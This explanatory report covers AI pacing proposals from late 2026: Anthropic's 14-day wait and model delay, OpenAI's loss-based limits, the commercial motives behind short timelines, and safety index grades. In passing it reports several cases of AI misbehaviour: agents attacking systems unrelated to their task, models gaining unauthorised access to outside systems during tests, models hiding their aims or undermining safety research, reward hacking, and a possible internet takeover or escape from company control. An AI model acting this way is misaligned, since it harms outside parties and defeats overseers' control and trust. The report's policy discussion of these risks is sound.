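In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. The second was what he calls the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their assigned task.

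The incident did little damage, but Amodei argued that a more capable group of agents that was similarly misaligned could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that in six to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the whole internet, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. By this argument, the same misbehaviour does more harm if companies make agents more capable without making them better aligned.

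If METR's time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will be about three times as long after six months and ten times as long after a year. Agents will therefore quite likely be much more capable by September 2027, though their hacking ability may not grow at the same rate as their ability to finish software tasks. Amodei gave no probability for the disaster, so his timeframe of six to 12 months is more a warning than a forecast.

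His claim about acceleration is better supported for Anthropic than for the industry as a whole. METR found a rough doubling at Anthropic, but Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration of its own research.

Amodei had called the idea of substantially slowing AI untenable in *The Adolescence of Technology*, eight months before the September essay. He argued that if one company did not build it, others soon would, and that if democracies held back, authoritarian countries would carry on. He thought only a slight slowdown was possible, and only if export controls on chips hindered those countries.

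In January he already thought that AI might be building its successors by itself within one or two years, so a shorter timeline can't explain his change of mind. By September he believed he could see the acceleration he had predicted inside his own company, and the incident had given him a real example of misaligned agents working together.

Amodei also said he had rejected the pause that many people called for in 2023 because he didn't see what anyone would have done with the extra time. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way, so studying their alignment felt to him like studying human psychology through "experiments on bacteria". Today's models, by contrast, misbehave in instructive ways. He thinks if pacing gave researchers an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability, they could greatly reduce the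 risk of something going seriously wrong.

This is a good explanation of why extra time is more useful now than in 2023, but it does not answer his January 2026 objection that rivals would not stop. To address that objection, he wants governments to make every company in democratic countries slow down together, and then to seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, to the extent that anyone can verify it.

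In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, Amodei still considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". But he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

### What Anthropic has agreed to do

Anthropic's first commitment, made in September, was to host embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Their job is to check that Anthropic follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that they will come from several organisations and see roughly what the company's own risk assessment teams see. They will also monitor how much AI research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents,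 and how the company divides its computing power. Some had begun work by the end of November.

Evaluators do not themselves slow anything down, but Amodei put them first because without them nobody could verify that a company was keeping a promise to slow down. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the media scholar David Karpf objects that bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties, whereas METR can't penalise anyone (Karpf, 2026).

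Anthropic's redactions to METR's November assessment suggest another limit. METR still had the right to say that Anthropic had removed material and whether its findings depended on that material, so readers can at least know how much they are taking on trust.

Anthropic took the other main steps on November 30. Whenever it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will now wait 14 days before using it to help make later models more capable, though it may use it for safety research during that time. Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next generation of models from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company will use the time to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and that it will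 extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

Amodei also listed some less noticed measures. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the classifiers that catch misuse. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities research to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capabilities leads. These moves may slow the company more than the 14-day wait, because the people best at making models more capable will be doing other work year-round.

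Anthropic took these steps voluntarily. In February it had given up its promise to pause, and the threshold for automated AI research that it said it had met on November 10 did not require it to wait. Amodei hopes to "formalize" the steps over time. Until Anthropic adds them to its Responsible Scaling Policy, it can shorten or end the wait without the board approval that changing the policy requires. It also decides for itself which models advance the frontier.

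| Measure | Who has to act | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic | Work has begun |
| 14-day wait | Anthropic | In effect, as an experiment |
| Delay to the next model | Anthropic | In effect until January, perhaps longer |
| Controls, audits and board oversight | The six companies in the accord | Voluntary |
| Shared limits on capability | All leading companies | OpenAI's proposal |
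| 60-to-90-day wait | Congress | Amodei's proposal |
| International pacing | Governments | A request from Amodei and from employees |

Amodei wants a law with five parts. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they started to train a frontier model or use one internally, undergo testing and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a broader provision would control the pace of frontier development. The speed limit includes the longer wait, which Amodei calls a "control rod", after the rods that slow a nuclear reaction.

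Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter rules in most areas, and he does not want companies to escape liability for harm just because they complied with the law. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees with both points, though he criticises much else in the proposal. These two positions make it harder to dismiss the whole plan as an attempt to get a weak federal law that would block stronger state ones.

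### How much time the waits would buy

If a model's time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or about 110 days, then in d days it grows by

2^(d/110) − 1

This comes to 9% in 14 days, 30% during the six-week delay, 46% in 60 days and 76% in 90 days. If Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as it did before October 2025, as METR estimates, six weeks of progress now equals twelve weeks of progress then, and two weeks equals four.

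A delay to one model happens once, whereas the wait comes round again with every new frontier model. Suppose that a company produces one every c days, that each needs the last one's help, and that research stops completely during a wait of w days. Its pace then falls to

c / (c + w)

of what it was. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 about ten weeks apart, so 70 days is a reasonable value for c.

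| Wait | Pace compared with no wait |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 83% |
| 60 days | 54% |
| 90 days | 44% |

On these figures, a 14-day wait would slow progress by at most a sixth, while a wait of 60 to 90 days would roughly cancel the doubling that METR found. Amodei's proposed law would therefore be about enough to return Anthropic to its 2025 pace, but the company's own experiment would not be enough.

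But research doesn't stop during the wait. Staff can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse, much as OpenAI's researchers turned to other models when the company restricted work on Astra. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) accounts for this. It adds the waits to a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two, but even the legal version, with its 60-day wait, would gain only about a third of a year.

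The result depends on one model of a process nobody has yet seen completed, and a different model could easily give a delay half or twice as long. But the main reason for the small effect seems sound: a rule about the newest AI model can't do much to slow a company that has another nearly as good.

A wait also has value beyond delaying superintelligence, because it gives a company time to look for dangerous flaws in a new model before the model helps build its successor. Fourteen days is enough for some of this work, such as Anthropic's automated search for jailbreaks, but not for slower studies such as its laboratory trial on dangerous biology.

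The six-week delay is harder to judge because it is meant for finishing particular safeguards, and Anthropic has not published a list of what must be ready before training starts. Six weeks is not enough time to build security against state-backed hackers, but it could help substantially with work that was nearly done, such as the monitoring of internal development due by January 1.

### OpenAI's limits on capability

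OpenAI instead proposed to limit how capable AI becomes at each stage, however long that takes. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and Brockman wrote that there was reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their argument that even a perfectly aligned AI "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". The limits would rise as safety methods improved, and companies would have to show that their safeguards worked before passing each one.

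Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested a way to measure this on November 22. After pretraining, a model gives a probability to every possible next token, meaning a word or part of a word. Its loss is the average over a test text of

−ln(probability given to the token that came next)

and its perplexity is e^loss. A model that always predicted the next token with certainty would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

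OpenAI tests its models on its own internal code, which it keeps out of their training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss on this code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems once it had fallen to about 0.76. That is a fall in perplexity from 2.7 to 2.1, where 2.7 means that GPT-3.5 was about as unsure of the next token as someone choosing between 2.7 equally likely options. Because such a small drop in loss separates an early chatbot from models that can do new mathematics, limits based on loss would have to be quite precise.

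Under Pachocki's plan, each company would promise not to train a model below a certain loss until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. This is an if-then commitment with a numerical threshold, which is easier to apply than the descriptions in today's safety frameworks, where companies struggle to say whether a model could replace a researcher or help someone make a weapon. Loss also falls fairly predictably as computing power grows, so a company would usually know before it started training whether the model would go below the limit.

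A limit on loss is probably better than a limit on computing power alone, as a METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argued, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using chips more efficiently. A company that learned to get twice as much from each chip could improve its models without exceeding a cap on chips, but its loss would still fall.

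Perplexity lets a company compare its models with one another, but it doesn't measure what Altman and Brockman said they wanted to limit. It has no natural point at which a model is as clever as a person, or twice as clever. Someone would have to decide which perplexity counts as "too far beyond people", and that threshold would be as contentious as any in use now.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). In it, he published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but he saw three problems with basing a limit on loss. Loss misses much of what makes a model capable, companies could easily game it, and it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which they reward a model for outputs that score well.

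Kaplan's best evidence comes from two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. Both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index because of what OpenAI did after pretraining. METR found that Anthropic's best models gained about 15 points a year on a similar index before October 2025. If the two scales match, o1's extra training raised its capability by about as much as a year of progress, and a limit on loss would not have reflected any of that gain.

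In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to measure the general size of this gap. Among reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity grew 52% as fast as capability at the frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same is true of the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure it would be, because his figures come from a period when no company had a reason to work around a cap, and a company that did would put more money into reinforcement learning.

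Kaplan warned that this "may be a more dangerous path". Rewarding a model for high scores can teach it to cheat to get them, and a limit meant to make AI safer could lead companies to rely more on this kind of training.

Each company also tests on its own private code, so a 0.76 from OpenAI would not be directly comparable to a 0.76 from Anthropic. A company could make itself look further from a limit than it is by choosing code that is harder to predict. A common test text that evaluators kept secret would solve much of this problem, and Kaplan's answer included embedded evaluators. The Rupture Brief notes that neither of OpenAI's essays mentions an outside check.

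OpenAI presented all this as a standard for companies to agree on, and did not say that it had already adopted a limit of its own. Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control of the future. No one could show that OpenAI had broken that commitment until it was too late to matter, though it sounds like the strongest anyone made in 2026. They also say that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost". That was a more concrete sacrifice, but it did not commit the company to pause again.

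The exchange did have one immediate result. OpenAI published its figures first, although Pachocki acknowledged that doing so would give competitors a clearer picture of its position, and Anthropic published its own twelve days later. Amodei uses the term "race to the top" for cases like this, in which one company's good practice puts pressure on the others.

### Are the steps too small?

Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician, thinks the 14-day wait is absurdly short. If the most dangerous capabilities are six more generations of Claude away, as he supposes, the waits would add up to only 84 days. He had compared the race to superintelligence to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow down to 50. After the second essay, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) that he should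 have said 85. The pace figures above support his comparison fairly well. Assuming research stops during the wait, they amount to slowing by a sixth, which would bring the car down to 75.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project calls the second essay a step in the right direction but disagrees with Amodei about how much time alignment needs. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress. The United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, so he thinks a slowdown within one country can't be enough. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the pause to persuade China that the United States was serious about a deal.

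This disagreement is deeper than the one about 14 days. If Amodei is right that a year or two of extra work would greatly reduce the danger, pacing in democratic countries might be enough, although the measures he has proposed so far would probably not provide that much time. If Lifland is right, a 90-day wait is also too short. Nobody has shown how long it takes to align AI much smarter than people. OpenAI tried to set a deadline only once, giving its Superalignment project four years, but the project ended after ten months.

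Other critics complain that the leaders are mostly asking someone else to act. In *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Landymore (2026) sarcastically implied that Altman could do something about it himself. Karpf agrees with Amodei about the race to the bottom, but he does not believe an AI company can be relied on to restrain the industry when the company's moral concerns conflict with its interests.

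Amodei replies that a company can do only so much alone. He wrote in September that some of the most useful kinds of coordination would need government support, because competitors that agree to hold back a product may be breaking competition law. He also called his own six-week delay "very substantial", given that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The arithmetic partly supports him. Suppose Anthropic is three months ahead and its rivals do not wait. At the 83% pace in the table, a 14-day wait for each model would let it keep some of its lead for 18 months. With a 60-day wait, its rivals would catch up after six and a half months. If every company had to wait, none would fall behind by waiting, so a company can honestly ask for a 60-day law while adopting a much shorter wait on its own.

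That doesn't explain why Anthropic chose 14 days. At 30 days, its pace would be 70% and a three-month lead would last about ten months, most of the time Amodei's warning covers. Since research continues during the wait, the lead would in practice last even longer. Anthropic could also have promised to lengthen the wait if a test found a serious flaw, or if a rival adopted a waiting period too. Amodei said only that the waiting period was an experiment and might get longer.

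There is a fair case for starting small, because nobody has tried any of this before. Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) that "no one knows" what pacing means or how to carry it out. He expects governments to try it eventually, and thinks they will adopt a flawed version if nobody has worked out a better one by then. Twelve days later, Anthropic had a waiting period with a stated length. If it publishes what its researchers did during the first few waits, and how much the waits slowed them down, legislators will learn more from that than from any forecasting model.

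In January Anthropic must decide whether the safeguards for its next model are good enough to begin pretraining. The company's policy options for the pace of AI development are due the same month.

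## Do short timelines serve the companies' commercial interests?

Short timelines help the companies raise money, hire people and get politicians' attention, but that doesn't show that their leaders made them up. The best test so far is the prospectus that Anthropic published in October 2026 before it sold shares to the public, because US law penalises companies that mislead investors. Anthropic told investors much the same about the dangers of AI as Amodei tells everyone else, though in calmer language. It also presented automated AI research as central to its business, and the prospectus made it seem less willing to slow down alone than it turned out to be five weeks later.

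### How a forecast can make money

The same prize is worth more today if it will arrive sooner. An investor who wants a return of 15% a year values a payment of V dollars in t years at

V / 1.15^t

This investor would pay 76 cents today for a dollar due in two years and 25 cents for a dollar due in ten. If a chief executive persuades the investor that AGI will come in two years rather than ten, a share of its profits becomes worth three times as much to the investor today.

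Warnings can also serve companies' commercial interests, because calling a product dangerous makes it sound powerful. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue in *The AI Con* (2025) that promises of AI utopia and warnings of AI doom feed the same hype, since both treat the technology as far more capable than it is. They point to products that companies sold as intelligent but that made up facts or worked poorly. That evidence is dated, since models can now finish some tasks that take skilled people three days, but it doesn't follow that every forecast is honest.

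Sceptics have better evidence in the history of the safety promises. Anthropic's promise to pause helped it recruit staff from 2023, according to critics such as Habryka, and Anthropic withdrew the promise when keeping it might soon have become very expensive. Markov told a court that OpenAI's Charter had served to attract idealistic employees. Both companies benefited from their promises years before keeping them would have required any sacrifice.

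Sceptics also point to the timing of Anthropic's June report on AI that builds AI. The Miami Herald notes that Anthropic confidentially filed a draft prospectus on June 1, three days before the report came out. Fortune (2026) wrote that the company was urging an industry-wide pause just as it prepared to go public. In the passage the Miami Herald quotes, however, Anthropic asked only for the world to keep "the option to slow or temporarily pause" development. The timing is suggestive, but a company that publishes often will publish something close to any financial milestone.

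### Reasons to think the leaders mean it

Some leaders held these views before they had a product. In 2011, Legg gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028. In February 2015, ten months before he helped found OpenAI, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. But DeepMind was a year old in 2011 and needed investors, and Altman's post was about the danger of AI rather than when it would arrive.

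Warnings can also hurt the companies that make them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*, reports that Anthropic told investors its positions on safety could bring investigations, worse treatment in government contracts and rules that officials apply to it but not to its rivals. In November, nonprofits cited company leaders' own warnings in a lawsuit that seeks to halt frontier AI development.

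Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for all lawful purposes, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using the company's models, and the Department of War labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the label in September. The dispute shows that Anthropic will risk revenue for a principle, but it is only indirect evidence about timelines because the principle concerned how customers use its models.

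The State of AI, a news site, adds that no bank selling a company's shares wants headlines in which the company's head of alignment says there is no plan. It argues that a company that recruits people who worry about extinction will sometimes employ people who talk about it at an awkward moment. This is a good argument against the idea that such statements are part of a coordinated publicity campaign, but it is less relevant to a chief executive's forecasts, because he can choose when to make them.

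The companies' spending is at least consistent with their forecasts. According to Rijo, Anthropic had signed about $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases by early November, almost all for computing. That is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate of $17.0 billion a quarter. A company that expected AI to stall would be reckless to sign such contracts. But Anthropic's quarterly revenue had grown twelvefold in a year, and anyone who expected a few more years of strong growth might have signed them without believing that powerful AI would arrive by 2027.

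### What Anthropic told investors

Investors who buy shares in a public offering can sue the company over a serious misstatement or omission in its prospectus without proving that it meant to deceive them. The legal protection that listed companies usually get for their forecasts does not cover initial public offerings. A prospectus is therefore a better guide to the claims a company is willing to defend than an essay or a podcast.

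But the law also encourages companies to list too many risks, because investors sue over the ones they leave out. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted 69,800 words of risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. That length is better evidence of the caution of Anthropic's lawyers than of Amodei's beliefs. Specific admissions are more informative, such as Anthropic's disclosure that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests.

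The table compares the main points of the prospectus with what Anthropic and Amodei have said elsewhere. The last entry in the middle column is Mowshowitz's interpretation in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), not a quotation from the prospectus.

| Subject | To investors | To the public |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | "Catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" | Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25% |
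| Automated research | Models increasingly do Anthropic's research, including its safety research | AI progress has become drastically faster; full recursive self-improvement needs a speed limit |
| Safety costs | Capabilities may advance faster than safety measures; Anthropic may delay or withhold models | Dozens of staff moved to safety work; next model delayed |
| Politics | Its positions may provoke a backlash, but it expects to keep speaking out | Congress should pass binding rules |
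| Slowing down alone | It will host outside evaluators, but other steps must cover the whole industry | In September, much the same; on November 30, a 14-day wait and a six-week delay |

Reporters and critics read the passages on danger differently. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, called them perhaps the wildest ever from a company about to go public. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was playing down the danger "quite a lot" and trying to sound like a normal company. Both descriptions are fair, because Nolan was comparing the document with other prospectuses and Mowshowitz was comparing it with what Anthropic's leaders say they believe. If Amodei's own estimate is right, there is at least a one in ten chance of a catastrophe that would cost investors far more than their money, and the phrase "catastrophic or existential risks" doesn't convey how likely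 he thinks that is.

Amodei has softened his language in public too. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes a September interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. By Soares's account, Amodei changed the subject, and the closest he came to an answer was that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". With a share sale two months away, he would have had little reason to tone down extinction warnings if they were mainly advertising.

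Bender thinks the lab leaders exaggerate the danger, while Soares thinks they understate it and do too little about it. Soares argues that if a company builds superintelligence because it thinks others would do so less safely, it has a duty to do everything it can to change the situation that forces that choice.

The row on automated research matters most for timelines. Anthropic warned investors that misbehaving models could undermine its safety research or plant weaknesses in the training of later models. It also wrote that it might become less able to measure its models' alignment, because they had become better at hiding their aims. These warnings match its public reports. But Mowshowitz concluded that "closing the loop", which he equates with recursive self-improvement, was Anthropic's core business plan, and that the company expected to lose to its rivals if it failed.

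Amodei had called for a speed limit on the same process six weeks earlier. The two positions are compatible if a law applies the limit to every company, because Anthropic could then slow down without falling behind its competitors. Without such a law they conflict, and Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as showing that the company would keep racing.

A week later, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) warned investors that the company might "imminently" meet its threshold for AI-accelerated research. Anthropic could face lawsuits if it had no basis for this warning, and METR's findings, published three days afterwards, suggest that it had one. However, the warning could also help Anthropic, because many investors would be pleased to hear that a company's progress was about to double.

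No other leading AI company has offered quite the same test. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft went public long before their leaders began to forecast AGI, so the Meta prospectus in Mills's comparison, from 2012, describes a social network. OpenAI has confidentially filed a draft, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, wrote in October that its offering was expected next year. Its prospectus should be especially useful if it covers the March 2028 target for an automated researcher, because OpenAI would then have to tell investors what happens to the business if its models reach its Critical threshold and it has to halt development.

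### The share price on November 30

Anthropic's shares rose 15.86% on the day it announced the delay to its next model, closing at $106.45, their highest close since they began trading on November 19. The rise has several possible explanations besides investors rewarding safety. *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026) reports that bargain hunters were probably buying after the price had dipped below the $83 offer price the week before. Other technology shares also rose that day, including Alphabet's by 7.4%. The same day, Reuters reported that Anthropic had found a weakness in encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, which may have impressed investors more than the delay did.

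Even if the delay was the cause, investors may have decided that six weeks would cost little, or that a company that needs extra safeguards must have a remarkable model coming. The stock is also very volatile. It fell by more than 10% on its second day of trading (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*).

The date of the announcement is more informative than the price. If Anthropic had wanted to use the delay to sell shares, it would have announced the delay before November 19, not eleven days after. A sceptic could reply that Anthropic waited because it feared investors would dislike the news. That would be a fair complaint about its candour, but it would also mean that Anthropic expected this safety measure to put investors off rather than attract them. The announcement had other audiences too, though. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the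 release of its next AI model*, notes that the company was facing mounting criticism from AI safety advocates, once its closest allies, and Anthropic hires many of its staff from that group.

### Could Anthropic afford to stop?

In *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) proposes judging safety commitments by whether someone has the authority to pause, whether the company has the money to sustain a delay, and what happens to managers who bypass the rules. He suggests that a finance chief calculate the cost of a 90-day delay before approving any launch.

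Anthropic would pass the 90-day test easily. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent about $17.5 billion, including $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. If every customer had stopped paying for those three months, it would have used at most $15.5 billion, about 12% of the roughly $131 billion it held at midyear. Most customers, though, would keep paying for existing models while they waited for the next one. The public offering then raised more. Anthropic (2026) reported that the offering covered 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion, some of which went to existing shareholders.

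Anthropic's computing contracts make a longer pause, of several years, much more dangerous to the company. Mills reports that some of them require minimum payments whatever the demand, while Anthropic's customers can cut back fairly quickly, and that a missed obligation could trigger defaults on other contracts. Anthropic also no longer promises to keep itself able to afford a pause. Its spending on computing suggests that it believes its forecasts, but also makes it harder for the company to respond to them with a long pause.

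After a share sale, Anthropic's public shareholders cannot vote to force a release. According to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders have 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the board. Public shareholders instead influence the company through the share price, which affects staff pay and the cost of raising more money.

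Shareholders who want more caution have little power either. Sharma found that to enforce the trust agreement in court, outside investors must hold at least 10% of certain voting shares for a year and keep them throughout the case. At Anthropic's present value, that stake would cost tens of billions of dollars. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, so the decision to stop remains largely with the people who gain most from continuing.

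### Why sincerity matters less than it seems

An insincere forecast can still lead a company to build a useful safeguard. Anthropic's automated red-teaming system would find the same jailbreaks even if the company had built it only to impress customers. A sincere forecast can also weaken a company's promises, and Karnofsky's seems to have helped end Anthropic's commitment to pause. The safeguards are therefore a better place to start than the sincerity of the forecasts when judging whether people are safer.

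Whether leaders sincerely believe in short timelines matters more for predicting what a company will do in situations its policy doesn't cover. Their sincerity is hard to judge because a company that believed in short timelines and one that pursued profit would act the same way most of the time. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a forum writer infers that Anthropic plans to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause and use its lead for alignment research. Until the pause, a company with this plan would look just like one that only wanted money, since both would buy chips, sell the best model they could and hire the best researchers. The writer also doubts that Anthropic will have even a month's lead.

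One way to tell conviction from commercial interest is to compare what a company asks for in private with what it supports in public. In October, a bill that Anthropic had drafted leaked. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says the bill was not clearly better than no law at all, because it would have overridden so many state laws. By November 30, Amodei had written in an essay that states should be free to pass stricter rules in most areas. He may have changed his mind or responded to the criticism. If Anthropic's lobbyists now ask for what he wrote, that will be better evidence than the essay.

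Actions are most revealing when an insincere company would be unlikely to take them. Bayes' rule shows how much an observer should learn from each:

odds of sincerity afterwards = odds before × (chance of the action if sincere ÷ chance if insincere)

The chances in this table are invented for illustration, and the observer starts at 50%.

| What the company does | Chance if sincere | Chance if insincere | Belief that it is sincere |
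|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that powerful AI is near | 90% | 70% | 56% |
| Extends a delay while a rival pulls ahead | 30% | 3% | 91% |
| Ends the delay on time | 70% | 97% | 42% |

The warning barely changes the observer's mind because sincere and insincere companies would both give it, but a costly delay changes it a great deal. Ending the delay on time is only weak evidence of insincerity, since a company that truly feared its rivals would often do the same.

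Anthropic's delay, six weeks so far, belongs between the first two rows. It has been short, the company could easily bear it, and the shares went up. If a rival releases a clearly better model in January and Anthropic still decides that its safeguards need more time, sceptics will find that decision much harder to explain.

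## Who checks whether a company is ready for its own dates?

Several outside groups check parts of a company's preparation, but none can force it to be ready by the date its leader gives. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades companies on their plans for the AI they say they will build. In July 2026, no company scored above a D+. In October, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from the company's models was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do great harm. California and the European Union now require companies to follow the safety frameworks they write, but a company can still rewrite its framework when it nears a threshold.

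### Grades for planning

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies in six domains. The institute's staff collected evidence up to June 3 from public documents and a survey, and sorted it into 37 indicators across the domains. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then gave letter grades in the domains they knew best, each deciding how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain and then averaged the domain grades.

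The existential safety domain comes closest to testing whether companies are ready for their own dates. The institute notes that many of the companies expect AGI within two to five years, and argues that their plans should match their stated timelines. Ideally, a company would have a research agenda that is highly likely to solve the problem of controlling AGI, clear criteria for when it would halt, and a roadmap for building defences against state hackers before it builds the models that need them.

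| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D | D− | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | F |

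The institute found no company that had an explicit public strategy for keeping AGI under control or a published numerical limit on the chance of losing control. Tech Brew's *AI labs score poor marks in safety group’s latest report card* (2025) shows that the companies had also received only Ds and Fs for existential safety the previous winter. Half a year later, the companies were closer to their leaders' dates, but the reviewers still saw no credible plan.

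The D+ covers safety research and support for outside researchers as well as planning. According to the institute, the top three companies scored above the rest only because of their research and support for outside researchers. The standard is no stricter for companies with shorter timelines. xAI and Mistral both received an F, although Musk expects AI smarter than any human by 2027 and Mistral's leaders play down the risks of advanced AI. Of the two, only Mistral's lack of a plan is consistent with what its leaders say.

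The index also can't measure what companies spend on protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose it. The grades are therefore least informative about security against state hackers. That security probably takes longer to put in place than any other safeguard the companies have discussed, so it is the most likely to be late.

Mistral told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026) that the index's method penalises companies that release their weights, whose customers can add the safety controls they need. The complaint is reasonable for everyday safeguards, but a customer can't plan for what Mistral would do if it built AGI. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer the survey, so the reviewers had less evidence about them.

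Axios also points out that the institute has long pushed for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Two of the 37 indicators reward companies for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a statement against superintelligence that the institute organised. A stricter panel would probably lower every company's grades without changing the order much, so the ranking is more reliable than the failing grades.

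### Weaker promises to stop

The institute's most useful evidence comes from comparing successive versions of each framework. Google DeepMind wrote in the first version of its framework that it "would put on hold" development or deployment if its safeguards were not ready. In the second version its response "may involve" doing so, and the third has no such commitment. In April 2026 Meta replaced its 2025 framework's instruction to stop at the critical threshold with "Develop with Mitigations". OpenAI's 2023 framework had allowed it to deploy a model only if the risk was medium or lower after safeguards.

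With Anthropic's February rewrite, all four companies have now weakened a promise to stop. Anthropic did not start the trend, since Google DeepMind had dropped its own promise in September 2025, five months before Anthropic's rewrite. However, one reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

Two studies from 2025 scored companies in more detail. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by researchers at the risk-management nonprofit SaferAI, assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were between 8% and 35%. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators for its own grades on frameworks, so the two assessments are not fully independent.

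The other study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), scored sixteen companies on eight commitments from 2023, using only what the companies had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero. A zero means a company published no evidence of the work, though it may have done some in private.

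An assessor needs inside access to settle that kind of doubt. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk that AI agents working inside the companies could escape the companies' control. The report covered models from that period and did not assess whether the companies would be ready for later ones.

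### Why METR's reassurance will expire

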